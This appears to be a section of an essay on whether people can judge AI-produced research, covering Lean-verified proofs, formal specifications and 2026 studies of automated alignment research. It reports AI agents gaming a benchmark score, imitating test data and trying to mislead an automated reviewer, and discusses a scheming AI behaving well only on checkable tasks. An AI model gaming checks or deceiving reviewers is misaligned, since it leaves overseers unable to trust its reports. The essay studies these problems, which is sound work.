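Experts found the manuscripts slow to judge by reading. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor,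 he would have thrown it away.

Even with a Lean proof, people still have to check what the theorem says. OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows what this involves. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in a finite time, and published a Lean version. Accepting the result on that basis raises several questions:

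- **Does the code compile without hidden assumptions?** A computer can do most of this check, but someone has to look at which axioms the code uses.
- **Is the theorem in the code the one that the prize problem asks for?** The author of *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) could find no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed this or audited the axioms.
- **Does the written paper contain the same proof as the code?** *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that it does not.

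Hansen's team found that the Lean versions of results in the paper often put stronger conditions on the functions than the paper does. As a simplified example, suppose a paper states a result for every curve whose slope stays within a limit, but the code proves it only for curves whose slope and curvature both stay within limits. The code is correct, but it doesn't confirm the paper's broader claim. If the paper later applies that claim to a sharply bent curve, its argument may fail even though the code passes Lean's checks.

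The theorem is probably true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true can't rely on the code as evidence that the paper's argument is correct.

The mathematicians had an official statement of the prize problem to compare with the code, but someone validating a formal definition of harm has only an idea of harm that people have never fully written down.

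A proof also gives little information about the system that produced it. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. A theorem's correctness doesn't depend on who found it, but to decide how far to trust the AI's other work, people would need to know how it found the theorem and how often it failed.

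### The cost of saying what you want

Software engineers face a similar problem when they outsource work. A company that orders part of an app may get back thousands of lines of code. In principle, formal verification could confirm that the code does what the company wants. In practice, writing a formal statement of what it wants can take as much work as writing the code, and the company may not know exactly what it wants. The formal specification of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, had more than half as many lines as the program.

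A specification also becomes harder to check as it grows, because its requirements can interact. Ten requirements form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Each pair may need its own part of the proof, and people may have to consider whether the two requirements together still mean what they intended.

Engineers can sometimes reduce how much people have to read by proving more. If they verify a program written in C, the theorem depends on a formal description of C's long and complicated rules, which somebody has to check. But if they also verify the compiler and the processor, the final theorem describes only what the machine does. An error in the description of C would either make the proof fail or make no difference to the theorem.

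One verification researcher suggests doing something similar for alignment. Human values would be an extremely complicated part of any specification, so perhaps the top-level goal could leave them out, and the AI could build a detailed model of people as an intermediate step towards that goal. This could save a great deal of checking, but only if someone finds a simple goal that requires the AI to treat people well. The specification would be shorter, but people would still have to judge whether the goal has that property, which is the same kind of validation problem.

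### Research that experiments can settle

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people evaluate them. What he calls "number go up" work tries to improve a clear measure, such as how often a model deceives its users. Normal science relies on experiments that take judgment to interpret, but people can test the predictions of rival interpretations. Formal methods also help, and people have a fairly good record of judging whether mathematics is correct.

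Conceptual research has neither kind of support. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and no result shows who was right. Carlsmith gives philosophy and futurism as examples. In alignment, he includes descriptions of how AI might cause a catastrophe, overall arguments that a system is safe, and proposals that nobody can yet test, such as debate when Irving and colleagues first proposed it. He thinks people have a weak record of evaluating such work, because their disagreements last so long.

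This distinction narrows the dispute between Leike and Dai. Leike's example is a claimed bug, which someone can test by running the program, while Dai's example, philosophy, is purely conceptual. A conceptual topic can also become testable. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now run experiments on deceptive alignment, which they used to discuss mostly in theory.

People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of work instead of the work itself, as they do when they trust a colleague who is plainly trying to get things right. For an AI, Carlsmith suggests studying how its behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and examining its internal workings. A scheming AI could distort the behavioural evidence by behaving well on tasks people can check, and perhaps the internal evidence too, if it could manipulate its own internal states.

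Carlsmith therefore wants to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that this could produce AI researchers as good as top human experts without major conceptual advances. He expects that getting from there to a safe superintelligence will require conceptual work that people can't immediately test.

### When benchmarks can measure the result

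Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents as researchers on the most measurable kind of work. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the failure out of a small model. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

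A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 70% closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The researchers took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any one of them unimproved got zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

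Each failure also had one benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that agents tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise in this way.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The best AI method was also selected from about 150, and even if all of them were equally good, random variation would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

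The agents also tried to exploit the scoring. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, in ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Some attempts combined these tactics. None of the methods the team reported came from a detected attempt, but the monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that this model is bad at recognising.

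The experiment shows that people can make good use of proposals they didn't think of, provided they can measure the results. Nobody had to judge whether a method sounded plausible, but people did have to choose the benchmarks, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn are only proxies for how a model will behave in use. Their method doesn't help with a failure that nobody has thought to measure. They also cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is more dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment would let errors through.

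### When experts have to read the result

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents a task that no benchmark could score. The agents had to write papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was built for. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' paper as a conference reviewer would.

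| | Paper on personas | Paper on changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the research | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering, but their conclusions went beyond their evidence. In the second paper, they tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways.

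AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. However, it listed the most damaging problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues see signs in this that AI systems can judge research better than they can produce it, as Leike would hope. But they note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. A trial like Leike's, which mixed sound papers with subtly flawed versions of them, could distinguish between these explanations.

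The human reviewers were also judging work within their own abilities, since they had spent months on the same questions and had written better papers. Their verdicts show that specialists can recognise poor work in a field they know very well, which is much easier than recognising good work they could not have done. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and there were only two.

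Less specialised review is much noisier. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If reviewers disagree this much about ordinary AI research, one panel could easily approve a convincing proposal for aligning a superintelligence that another would reject.

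### Which proposals can people judge?

People have the best chance when a proposal has a measurable outcome, steps they can check one at a time, or feedback that arrives before a mistake becomes costly. Real proposals combine parts that differ in these respects:

| Proposal | What people can check | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that reduces deception | Results on tests the method's designer never saw | Whether the tests capture the deception that matters |
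| A theorem about debate | Each step of the proof | Whether its assumptions fit real judges and AI systems |
| A method for detecting backdoors | Whether it finds backdoors that researchers planted | Whether real deception resembles them |
| A formal goal for a superintelligence | Whether the formula is well defined and what follows from it | Whether a system that maximised it would act well |

Other researchers were able to repair the main theorem about prover-estimator debate because they could check the steps of its proof, and they didn't first have to agree on whether debate is a good idea. Nobody has a comparable way to find an error in the judgment that a formal goal captures what people care about.

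Feedback can also come too slowly to be useful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could try many methods because each took about half an hour to train. They expect some failures to appear only after an AI has worked independently for days, and measuring those failures reliably may take many long runs. Researchers could then improve an AI's capabilities faster than they could test whether it was still safe.

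People can't yet reliably judge a proposal whose main claim is about how a system far more capable than they are will behave once they can no longer correct it. They can test parts of the proposal on weaker systems, but they have to rely on a conceptual argument to extend the results to the more capable one. An AI that wrote the proposal could also be very good at making that argument sound convincing.
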